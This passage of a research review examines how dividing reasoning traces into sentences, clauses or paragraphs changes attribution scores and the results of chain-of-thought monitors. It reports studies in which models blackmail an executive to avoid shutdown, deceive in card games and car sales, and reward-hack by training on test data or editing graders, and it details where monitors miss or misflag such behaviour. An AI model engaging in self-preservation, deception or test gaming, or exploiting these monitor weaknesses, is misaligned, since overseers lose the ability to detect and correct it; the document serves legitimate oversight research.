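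To evaluate a ranking, they removed its highest-ranked units, up to a fifth of the earlier text units, and measured how far the log probability of the later unit fell. A better ranking should produce a steeper fall. They compared AttriCoT with the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors* on four models and five sets of problems, and AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 combinations. On GSM8K, it outperformed the better of two versions of the masking method by 3% to 19%. Asking a language model to name the important units did much worse than either method.

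The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because it rewards finding units whose removal lowers the log probability of the text the model wrote. AttriCoT measures that drop, whereas the older method measures shifts in the model's predictions for all possible tokens. The comparison also doesn't show which unit is best, because Wei and colleagues adapted the older method to use the same units as AttriCoT, with the trace divided at blank lines.

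They limited each trace to 100 units and merged neighbouring steps in longer ones, because the number of runs needed to evaluate a ranking grows with the square of the number of units. A trace with 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs, with the pairs chosen to keep the units similar in length. Each unit would contain four or five steps in a trace of 456 steps, the average Lee and colleagues found for one model. The method can't detect one step's effect on another in the same unit, so it misses more local connections in long traces than in short ones.

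The number of units also complicates comparisons between models and tasks. For a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average size of a score was 0.226 on GSM8K, where traces are short, and 0.051 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with much longer traces. Wei and colleagues note that the average generally falls as the number of units rises. A step's influence drops sharply over the next few steps, so a long trace has many more distant pairs with scores near zero. These pairs lower the average, so a lower average doesn't mean that each step matters less on hard questions. Dividing one trace more finely would probably add such pairs and lower its average too.

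A similar problem made the last steps look unusually influential in many of the results. A step near the end has only a few later units to influence, all nearby, while an early step's average includes many distant ones. Giving more weight to nearby units removed most of this advantage.

### When removed content comes back

Deleting a unit from a finished trace leaves the rest of the text fixed. If a researcher instead lets the model continue from the cut, it may write the missing content again a few sentences later. The answer then stays the same, and the content looks unimportant even if the model depends on it.

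Macar and colleagues tried to prevent this in their study of blackmail. The model plays an email assistant that its company plans to shut down, and it discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

They then measured how persistently a sentence's content returns. After resampling from the sentence, they searched the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the similarity was above a threshold, they resampled from that point and searched again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds before its content stops returning.

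Their second measure, importance++, uses only continuations in which the content never returns:

*importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]*.

The original measure in *Thought Anchors* requires only the immediate replacement, *Tᵢ*, to differ from *Sᵢ*, but here every later sentence *Tⱼ* must also differ from *Sᵢ*.

On the original measure, all types of sentence had roughly similar importance. On importance++, plans stood out, while sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Self-preservation was also the easiest content to remove, lasting one to four rounds. Its low ranking therefore depends on removing content throughout the trace.

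However, importance++ could mislead because it uses only the continuations in which the replaced sentence's content never reappears. Suppose a researcher replaces the sentence about the user's request in the hard-coding example and generates 100 continuations. In 70 of them, the model mentions the request again later and writes general code. In the other 30 it never mentions the request, and only 10 of those contain general code. The original measure uses all 100 continuations, 80% of which have general code. Importance++ uses only the 30, where the figure is 33%. This makes the sentence look far more important, but the model may have failed to mention the request in those 30 because it had already decided to hard-code. Importance++ would then count a result of that decision as a cause.

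### Whether this favours claims over sentences

Importance++ counts differently worded sentences as the same if they express similar content, much as a researcher who used claims as the unit would. This suggests that sentences are a poor unit for removal when a model repeats itself.

But the content that mattered most in the blackmail study was mostly plans, which a researcher could lose by extracting only claims. The method also needs sentences because it has to cut the text somewhere. It matches sentences by the similarity of their embeddings, so "The list is sorted" and "The list isn't sorted" could count as a match, although they make opposite claims. Every additional sentence also adds another chance of a false match, so long traces are harder to clear of a given idea.

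Rewriting content as a standalone claim also creates a problem when researchers put the claim back into the trace. Macar and colleagues compared inserting sentences that the model had generated at the same point in the trace with inserting handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11.4% of its own sentences and 24.5% to 27.6% of the others. In mathematics, by contrast, it ignored 32.3% of its own sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. An experiment that inserts a rewritten claim may therefore measure the model's reaction to unfamiliar wording as well as to the claim.

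The same researchers came closer to using content as the unit in a study of job applications. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name, and grouped similar sentences from different traces. They then calculated the average effect of each group's sentences on the chance of an interview. For one résumé, sentences reminding the model that it only had to decide whether to interview raised the chance by 4.9 percentage points. For another résumé, sentences noting that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points.

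Even identical wording didn't have a consistent effect. "The job is for a mid-level IT role" lowered the chance of an interview by 1.0 and 1.6 points for two résumés and raised it by 1.1 for a third. These differences are small and may be noise, but there is good reason to expect real ones, because the level of the job counts against a candidate who seems too senior and in favour of one who fits it. A claim with the same meaning can have different effects in different traces, so a researcher who combines all its appearances still needs to know where each one occurred.

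### Experiments that change the unit

Few studies have changed the unit while keeping the attribution method the same. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) did so for conversations in which a model calls tools such as a flight-booking system. Its program starts from a statement in the model's reply, finds the earlier messages that the statement depends on, and traces those messages back in the same way until it reaches the user's words or other outside information. The paper compares the resulting network of dependencies with one that language models annotated and people partly checked.

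They tested single words and sentences as the units that receive scores, with the score of a message equal to the highest score of any unit in it. The better choice depended on the attribution method:

| Attribution method | Better unit | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention across the whole model | Sentences | F1 for links higher by 0.16 on one set of conversations and 0.13 on the other |
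| AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head | Sentences on one set, mixed on the other | F1 for links higher by 0.11 on the first set |
| AttnTrace, which measures attention on random samples of the context | Words | F1 for links higher by 0.07 on one set, and recall of original sources by 0.28 |

Tang and colleagues explain the first result by attention's tendency to concentrate on punctuation and a few common tokens. One comma can dominate the score of a word-sized unit but has less effect on a sentence's score. Taking the highest score in each message probably makes this worse, since a 100-word message has 100 chances to produce a misleadingly high score. AttnTrace works better with small units because its samples can then include one part of a sentence and leave out another, but word-sized units also make it much slower.

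The comparison used one model and about 60 statements from each set of conversations, so the exact differences are uncertain. It also measured agreement with annotations, which may not match what influenced the model. Still, it shows that a unit can suit one attribution method and not another, even on the same text.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used attribution scores to train models to write shorter traces. After each step, they measure the log probability of the correct answer, *ℓₖ*. A step gets credit only for raising it above every earlier value:

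*Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − max_{j<k} ℓⱼ)*.

Training then penalises overlong answers, with most of the penalty falling on steps that contribute little.

Merging steps can change the score of a step outside the merged unit. Suppose a step's score is the amount by which it raises the log probability above its highest earlier value, or 0 if it doesn't. If the log probability starts at −3 and is −1, −2 and −0.5 after three successive steps, the steps score 2, 0 and 0.5. Merging the first two removes the measurement of −1, because it now falls in the middle of a unit. The merged unit scores 1 and the last step scores 1.5, three times its earlier score, although its text is the same.

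Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with several kinds of unit and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, the model scored 83.4% and used an average of 4,777 tokens.

| Unit used in training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 79.3% | 1,319 |
| Line breaks | 84.4% | 1,450 |
| Discourse markers, such as "wait" | 85.7% | 1,788 |
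| Windows of about 150 tokens | 83.6% | 1,353 |
| Windows of about 350 tokens | 86.5% | 1,597 |

They conclude that small pieces make estimates of importance less reliable. That may be true, but the table reports the models' accuracy after training, not the accuracy of the estimates. Sentences and 150-token windows also produced the shortest answers, so those models may have lost accuracy because training shortened their reasoning too much. A fairer comparison would adjust the penalty until all the models wrote answers of similar length.

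The way the method assigns credit may also favour large units. A plan often doesn't raise the probability of the correct answer until the model carries it out, as with sentence 13 in the base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*. With sentences as units, the plan gets no credit of its own and a large share of the penalty. A 350-token window can contain both the plan and the calculation, so they share a score. Li and colleagues partly compensate for this by also giving each token credit for gains at later steps.

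A deletion test provides direct evidence that the scores reflect importance. Steps were deleted from traces that had reached the correct answer, and the model then continued from there. Deleting high-scoring steps lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for random steps and 1.3 for low-scoring ones, with the steps matched for position and length. Repeating this test with sentences and other units would show directly which units give the most accurate scores.

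The best window size varied by contest. On the 2024 AIME, increasing the window from 350 to 650 tokens lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 29.0%, while 450 tokens worked best on the 2025 AIME. The method also allows at most 25 steps per trace, so a 12,000-token trace has windows of about 480 tokens regardless of the nominal size.

### Findings that survive a change of unit

Some measurements depend much less on the unit. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of personal descriptions that differed only in sex or race and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the person would default on a loan. Across three models, reasoning created 3,508 disagreements within pairs and resolved 620.

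To see how these disagreements developed, they divided each trace into ten segments of equal length. After each segment they made the model answer at once, and calculated the gap between its probabilities of answering "yes" for the two descriptions. In pairs where reasoning created a disagreement, the gap grew as the trace went on. They repeated the analysis for Qwen3-32B with 5 and 20 segments and fitted a straight line to the average gap each time:

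| Prediction | Pairs | Slope with 5 segments | With 10 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Reoffending | 56 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Credit default | 16 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The slopes shrink by a quarter to a half but remain positive. Pan and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the gap levelling off near the end of the trace. Finer segments also add measurements near the beginning, where the gap may not have started to grow. The first measurement comes a fifth of the way through the trace with five segments and a twentieth of the way through with 20.

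Extra boundaries would not change the main finding, because the measurement at each point depends on all the text before it, not on where the previous boundary was. They would add points to the same curve but change the increase that the researchers assigned to each segment. The result therefore supports the claim that the gap grows during reasoning better than any claim about which segment caused the growth.

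Grouping similar pieces of text can also make the exact boundaries less important. In another experiment, researchers generated 1,000 traces for each of several puzzles and grouped pieces with similar meanings across traces. They used the groups to predict how often a partial trace would lead to a correct answer. Sentences worked about as well as smaller pieces that separated the ideas within a sentence, and both predicted considerably worse without the grouping. This fits the view that recurring content matters more than where a sentence ends, but it is a weak test of that view because none of the methods predicted the outcomes very well, and predicting an outcome doesn't require knowing what caused it.

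### Masking and the links in *ReasoningFlow*

Changing the unit size can't settle whether attribution scores and human judgements describe the same connections. Lee and colleagues found that the links in *ReasoningFlow* matched the effects of masking little better than links to the nearest steps would have, and this result can be read in two ways.

The links may describe how a person would justify each step rather than how the model produced it. If so, an overseer who follows them would learn how the argument fits together, but not what caused the answer.

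Another possible explanation is that the links are right and masking measures influence poorly. Masking one step at a time misses a step's influence when another step repeats its content, just as removing one of two clauses has no effect when either is enough. *ReasoningFlow* makes this more likely because its rule is to link to the first statement of a repeated fact.

The nearest units also tend to score highest. Wei and colleagues found that influence falls rapidly with distance, and a sentence usually has an obvious connection with the one before it. Some of that influence may come from wording and grammar. The word "there" in "so I'll start there" depends on the clause about sorting, so masking that clause could change the prediction for "there" without affecting the decision to sort. Averaging over a whole unit mixes effects on wording with effects on decisions.

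A more informative test would exclude neighbouring steps and compare linked and unlinked pairs that are equally far apart. If masking had a larger effect on the linked pairs, proximity couldn't explain the difference. If masking didn't have a larger effect, researchers could resample the earlier step until its content no longer reappeared, then check whether the later step still occurred. A link that failed both tests would probably exist only in the annotator's reading of the trace. Repeating the tests with clauses and with merged steps would show how much the results depend on the unit.

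## How the choice of unit changes monitoring results

A monitor can evaluate a trace as a whole, locate a problem within it, or alert an overseer while the model is still writing. These tasks depend to different degrees on dividing the trace into units, and a unit that works well for one task can work poorly for another.

### A verdict on the whole trace

A monitor that reads a whole finished trace can report misbehaviour without dividing the text. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests only this ability. It pairs 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with 1,505 harmless counterparts. Some examples include a reasoning trace, and others include only a response. The researchers chose a yes-or-no verdict because it makes the correct label less ambiguous, but they note that real monitoring isn't necessarily binary.

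Among 22 language models tested as monitors, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54).

In a second version of the test, the monitor had to quote evidence whenever it reported misbehaviour. The researchers didn't score the quotations, but requiring them changed the verdicts, sometimes for the worse. For explicit safety violations, such as insecure code, monitors missed noticeably fewer cases but raised many more false alarms. For sycophancy and bias, they still missed many cases. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that these are often spread through a response, with no single passage to quote.

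### How false alarms add up

If an overseer divides a trace and condemns it whenever the monitor flags any unit, every extra unit is another chance of a false alarm. Let *q* be the probability that the monitor wrongly flags a harmless unit, and *n* the number of units. If the errors are independent, the probability of wrongly condemning a harmless trace is

*P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*.

Suppose that *q* is 0.1% and that the same trace has 30 paragraphs, 144 sentences or 300 clauses:

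| Unit | Number | Condemned if one flag is enough | Condemned only if two units are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 30 | 3.0% | 0.04% |
| Sentences | 144 | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| Clauses | 300 | 25.9% | 3.7% |

To keep the rate for clauses at 3.0%, the same as for paragraphs, the monitor could wrongly flag at most one in 10,000 harmless clauses.

This comparison assumes that the monitor is no more likely to wrongly flag a paragraph than a clause. That may exaggerate the disadvantage of clauses, because a paragraph contains more text that could mislead the monitor. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of paragraphs, ten times the rate for clauses, it would flag 26.0% of harmless traces, almost the same as with clauses. Smaller units increase false alarms only if the error rate per unit falls more slowly than the number of units rises.

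Correlated errors lower the share of traces that are wrongly flagged. If the monitor always misreads three neighbouring clauses together, the 300 clauses act like 100 independent groups, and the share falls from 25.9% to 9.5%. If it misreads either every clause in a trace or none, the share is 0.1%. Errors are likely to be correlated when all the clauses concern the same topic. For example, a monitor that mistakes a discussion of test files for cheating will probably do so repeatedly in one trace and never in most others.

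Requiring two flags greatly reduces false alarms, but it can miss misbehaviour that occupies only one unit. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer rule. It divides long traces into overlapping windows of up to 33,024 tokens, mainly because training on whole traces takes too much memory. The monitor scores each window, and during training, the trace's score is the average of the two highest. If these are 0.9 and 0.05, the trace scores 0.475, which would fall below a threshold of 0.5 despite the one alarming window. A short trace that fits in one window gets a single score.

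Even when every label is right, the way scores are combined can make a trace's total depend on the number of chunks. *SafeRBench* gives each chunk a risk score, such as +1.0 for directly harmful content, multiplies it by the chunk's position divided by the number of chunks, and adds the results. A trace that is directly harmful throughout scores 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 when divided into two chunks and 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1.0 = 2.5 when divided into four. *SafeRBench* also reports the share of tokens in harmful chunks, which is 100% in both cases.

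### Judging a unit without its context

A monitor that saw only the first sentence of the example trace could reasonably flag a plan to cheat, because the reason for rejecting that plan comes in the next sentence. Splitting the first sentence into clauses increases the risk of a false flag, because "so I could hard-code the answers" looks even more like a plan on its own. A paragraph keeps the idea and its rejection together, but in a longer trace the rejection might come several paragraphs later.

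A monitor that has all the earlier text can still misjudge a unit when the context it needs comes later. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a monitor that divides a trace into paragraphs and then into atomic statements. It checks each statement against the question and a running list of earlier verified statements. The list should help with a sentence such as "So it removes them", whose meaning depends on what came before, but it can't show that the model will drop an idea two sentences later. An overseer could give the monitor the finished trace and ask about one unit at a time, but the warning would come only after the model had stopped writing.

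Yan and colleagues use labels that distinguish between raising an idea and using it. The user describes a "factor" to look for in the trace. A factor is "Applied" if it substantively influences the model's reasoning or behaviour, and "Not Applied" if it is absent or only mentioned. If the factor is hard-coding test answers, the example trace should be labelled "Not Applied". The label depends on how an idea relates to the rest of the trace, so a monitor can seldom assign it from one clause.

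They also distinguish fine-grained factors from coarse-grained ones by how specifically the user describes the behaviour, not by the size of the text. For example, a fine-grained factor might be leaking a particular email address, while a coarse-grained one might be leaking private information in general.

OwlSight, a 4-billion-parameter monitor, was tested on 15,971 traces. The score is the share of "Applied" cases it identified multiplied by the share of "Not Applied" cases it cleared, times 100, so random guessing with equal odds would score 25. OwlSight averaged 69.6 with fine-grained factors and 66.8 with coarse-grained ones, while the best general-purpose model scored 68.3 and 55.1. For reward hacking, the category that includes hard-coding, OwlSight scored only 18.0 with fine-grained factors and 40.9 with coarse-grained ones. Using one decision threshold for every category may explain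 part of these low scores, but there is little reason here to trust OwlSight to distinguish a shortcut that a model rejects from one it takes.

### Locating the problem

Process reward models score mathematical solutions step by step, but an overseer of AI agents may need to find one bad action among hundreds. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with HackBench, a collection of 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research. Every record contains reward hacking, such as training on the test data or editing the program that grades the result. The agent did this unprompted in 41 records. In the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert the hacking commands and adjust the later output to match.

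The unit is a numbered command block, and the monitor has to list the numbers of the blocks that make up the hack. Half of the records have at least 264 commands, but the median number of hacking commands is one. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 69.7%, recall of 72.6% and F1 of 64.9. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many of the hacking commands (68.6%) but flagged more commands that weren't part of the hack, and its F1 was 53.0. All three metrics are calculated for each record and then averaged, so the average F1 can be lower than both average precision and average recall.

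Command blocks are easier to separate than units of prose because the log marks where each one starts and ends. But the scores still depend on how many commands each unit contains. If the hack is command 119 and a monitor names command 118, its F1 for that record is zero. If the units were groups of ten commands, both commands would fall in the group from 111 to 120, and the same answer would score 100. This error may matter little to an overseer who reads the surrounding commands anyway, but a program that automatically reverses the flagged command would reverse the wrong one.

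Since every record in HackBench contains a hack, the benchmark can't measure how often monitors would flag an honest agent. It also doesn't compare command blocks with other units. But when the researchers looked for natural hacks, they divided each record into eight chunks for the screening model, because it had found the most hacks that way in a pilot study. This is modest evidence that dividing a very long record helps a monitor detect problems, even if it must ultimately identify a smaller unit.

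People also find it harder to locate an error than to detect one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators to find the first false step in 18 physics solutions. The models that wrote the solutions had numbered the steps, so the annotators did not disagree about where each step began or ended. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but 43% on the exact step and 64% to within one step. A monitor's score for exact location therefore depends partly on how the researchers settled such disagreements.

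Their rules also treat it as exploration, not an error, when a model considers an approach and drops it as inadequate, but a false claim made along the way still counts as an error. The researchers marked the first false step rather than the one most responsible for the answer, because causal importance would have been harder to judge. These labels may therefore direct an overseer to a mistake that didn't affect the answer.

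A monitor can also flag a step that contains no error. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven monitors 50 sound solutions along with a false answer described as known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the supposed error in an interior step. The monitors had evidently detected that the conclusion didn't match the supplied answer and then selected a step as the error. An overseer should check that a flagged step is wrong, even when the monitor gives its exact number.

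### Warning while the model is still writing

An early warning has to rely on the text so far, and the unit determines how often the monitor can give one. A monitor that judges whole paragraphs must wait for each one to end, while one that judges sentences can act sooner but has less context for each decision. Some signals do appear early, and *ReasonOps* could partly predict from the moves in the first half of a trace whether the answer would be right.

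Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, study when a model becomes likely to deceive. They placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception gives an advantage, including a card game that rewards bluffing and a used-car sale in which the seller knows about hidden defects. The prompts never told the models to deceive. A program judged each outcome from the facts of the situation, for example by comparing the cards a player announced with the cards it played.

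The researchers resampled 50 continuations from each cut and recorded the share that ended in deception. They scored sentences with the advantage measure that Du and colleagues use, with deception as the outcome. A sentence that raises the share by more than 0.3 is a deceptive "commitment juncture", and one that lowers it by more than 0.3 is an honest one. With 50 continuations, the standard error is at most about 0.07 for each estimate and about 0.10 for the difference between two estimates, so the threshold is roughly three standard errors of the difference.

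Testing every sentence would have been too expensive. The researchers instead used a binary search to find where deception became more likely than not, then tested more cuts around the largest rise. This reduced the work to about 14 or 15 cuts per trace, though it still occupied 24 graphics processors for about six weeks. Their results cover 100,000 traces:

| Model | Deceptive traces with a sharp rise | Average position of the first rise | Honest traces with a sharp fall |
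|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58% of the way through | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 67% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 66% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57% | 71.0% |

When there is a sharp rise, at least a third of the trace usually remains in which to intervene. But for three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no sentence with a sharp rise. This could mean that deception became likely gradually, but the result also depends on the unit. If the deception rate is 0.2 before two sentences, 0.4 after the first and 0.6 after the second, neither sentence passes the threshold. As a single unit, the two sentences raise the rate by 0.4, which passes. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their estimates depend on segmentation, but they use only sentences.

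Two studies tested whether people could see the changes. In the first, crowd workers read excerpts from 100 traces that ended in deception. By majority vote, they predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the detected sentence and in 78.7% when it included that sentence. In the second, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. They chose "no clear decision yet" in 34.2% of responses. When they did choose a sentence, the majority choice matched the automatic one 96.8% of the time. The detected sentences are therefore usually meaningful to a reader, although the 96.8% excludes responses in which workers saw no decision. The labels are also flawed in one situation, a maze where a guide is paid per instruction, because any move off the shortest route is labeled deceptive even if the guide simply made a mistake.

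Since resampling is too slow for live monitoring, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise these sentences from the text so far and tested them on a situation left out of training. They measured how often a classifier ranked a deceptive juncture above an ordinary sentence boundary, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used only the words scored at most 0.544, while those that combined the model's attention patterns with its internal activations scored between 0.701 and 0.755. So a list of suspicious words is unlikely to work in new situations, whatever the unit. But the word-based classifiers only counted words and pairs of words, so the result is little evidence of how well a language model that reads for meaning would do.

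False alarms cost more during writing because they can disrupt sound reasoning. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) calculates how precise a monitor must be for its interruptions to help. If interrupting after a real error raises accuracy by *g* and interrupting sound reasoning lowers it by *h*, the share of correct flags must exceed

*π\* = h / (g + h)*.

For Mistral-7B, *g* was 3.7 percentage points and *h* was 7.6, so at least 67.3% of the flags had to be correct for the monitor to help. The minimum rose to 81.4% when the prompt asked the model to rethink actively. In the most favourable case, a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still help, provided it marked the exact step where the error occurred.

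Smaller units can make such precision hard to reach. Suppose one trace in 100 contains a single bad unit, and the monitor catches it 80% of the time but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless units. With the unit counts used earlier, about 21% of its flags would be correct for paragraphs, 5% for sentences and 3% for clauses. A monitor could use small units to notice possible trouble and read more of the trace before interrupting, though its warning would then come later.

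### Detecting misbehaviour without finding its cause

A monitor can reach the right verdict without identifying which part of the trace mattered. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a false hint that an expert endorsed a wrong option. They asked a GPT-5.4 monitor to identify the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. The monitor classified all 22 cases correctly, including the 11 in which the answer had changed.

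The monitor had also seen the correct answer. Every changed case ended with the hinted wrong option and every unchanged case with the correct option, so a rule that looked only at the final answer would have done equally well. The test therefore doesn't show that the monitor needed the trace or any particular sentence in it.

The researchers then looked for a cause inside the model by copying internal activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, to see whether this restored the correct answer. Seven such tests failed to isolate a compact mechanism. As they point out, this doesn't prove that none exists, and the effect may be distributed across the model. Of the selected traces, 73% mention the hint, but a monitor that highlighted the sentence mentioning it would not have shown that the sentence carried the hint's influence to the answer.

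Monitoring can also fail where there is causal evidence. In a second study, DeepSeek models and a Qwen model analysed code for security flaws. One direction in the 14-billion-parameter model's activations was associated with the reasoning step that identifies a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. Yet a jury of three language models, which had the code, the trace and a reference answer, gave the correct grade to only 42% of that model's analyses. Always choosing the most common grade would have scored 53%. Because the jury already had the relevant text, changing the boundaries between steps might not have been enough to fix its errors.

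### Experiments that divide the same trace

The studies by Yang, Hu, Merrill and their colleagues each use one way of presenting or dividing a trace, as do HackBench, OwlSight and SafeRBench. Li, Ma and colleagues don't compare units either. Two other experiments compare monitoring a whole trace with monitoring it in pieces, but neither isolates the effect of unit size.

Yeadon and colleagues had eight monitors judge 237 physics solutions written by three frontier models. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one condition, the monitor read the whole solution. In another, it judged the steps one at a time, without seeing later ones, and one flagged step was enough to reject the solution.

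| Measure | Whole solution | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of the shares of faulty and sound solutions judged correctly) | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Share of faulty solutions with the first false step located exactly | 0.261 | 0.196 |

The difference in accuracy is small but striking, because the method that was worse at locating errors was designed to examine every step. Yeadon and colleagues caution that the stepwise condition changes several things at once. It hides later context, divides the text and requires a separate decision for each step, so false alarms accumulate in long solutions. A monitor that saw the whole solution but judged each step separately might do better.

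Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Verification*, obtained the opposite result. They argue that the unit should fit the material, with a single statement for formal reasoning, where the dependencies are explicit, and a paragraph for ordinary prose, where extracting the exact premises is unreliable. Their method checks each unit after the ones it depends on and stops at the first error.

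Their formal task starts with a row of numbers and repeatedly adds neighbouring pairs until one number remains. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. The monitor either read everything at once or checked each addition separately, seeing only the two numbers being added. Its score combines how often it accepted correct work with how often it located the first error. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it read everything at once and 98.1 when it checked one addition at a time. With two starting numbers there is only one addition, so checking additions separately brought no improvement, and the scores were 99.6 and 98.7 respectively.

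For prose, they used the mathematics solutions in ProcessBench and gave the monitor each paragraph with all the paragraphs it had already approved. On the olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-32B's combined score rose from 35.9 to 65.2. The two parts of the score behaved differently:

| Monitor | Correct solutions accepted, whole → by paragraph | First errors located, whole → by paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% → 74.9% | 25.4% → 30.1% |
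| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% → 83.4% | 30.9% → 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0% → 79.9% | 22.4% → 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.5% → 84.0% | 33.7% → 49.4% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 90.0% → 64.6% | 30.9% → 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.1% → 67.2% | 47.3% → 57.6% |

Every monitor located more errors when it read by paragraph, but four of the six also rejected correct solutions more often. For Llama3.3-70B, the false alarm rate rose from 10.0% to 35.4%. An overseer who reviews every flag by hand might accept this, but one who automatically blocks flagged work probably wouldn't.

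Both experiments showed the stepwise monitor the earlier text but not the later text, so missing later context can't by itself explain why their results differ. The choice of monitors may explain part of the difference. Fang and colleagues used older and mostly small models, which may struggle to check a long solution in one pass, while Yeadon and colleagues included some of the strongest models available. Research on fact-checking similarly found that short claims helped weak checkers more than strong checkers. The tasks also differ, and a physics error may become obvious only when a later step gives an impossible result.

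Fang and colleagues did not test whole paragraphs as the unit for the additions, or single statements as the unit for the prose. They also changed the context along with the unit, giving each addition only its two inputs but each paragraph all the approved text before it. The near-perfect score on additions could come from the small unit, from leaving out irrelevant numbers, or from both. Checking one addition at a time with all the earlier ones included in the context would separate the two explanations.
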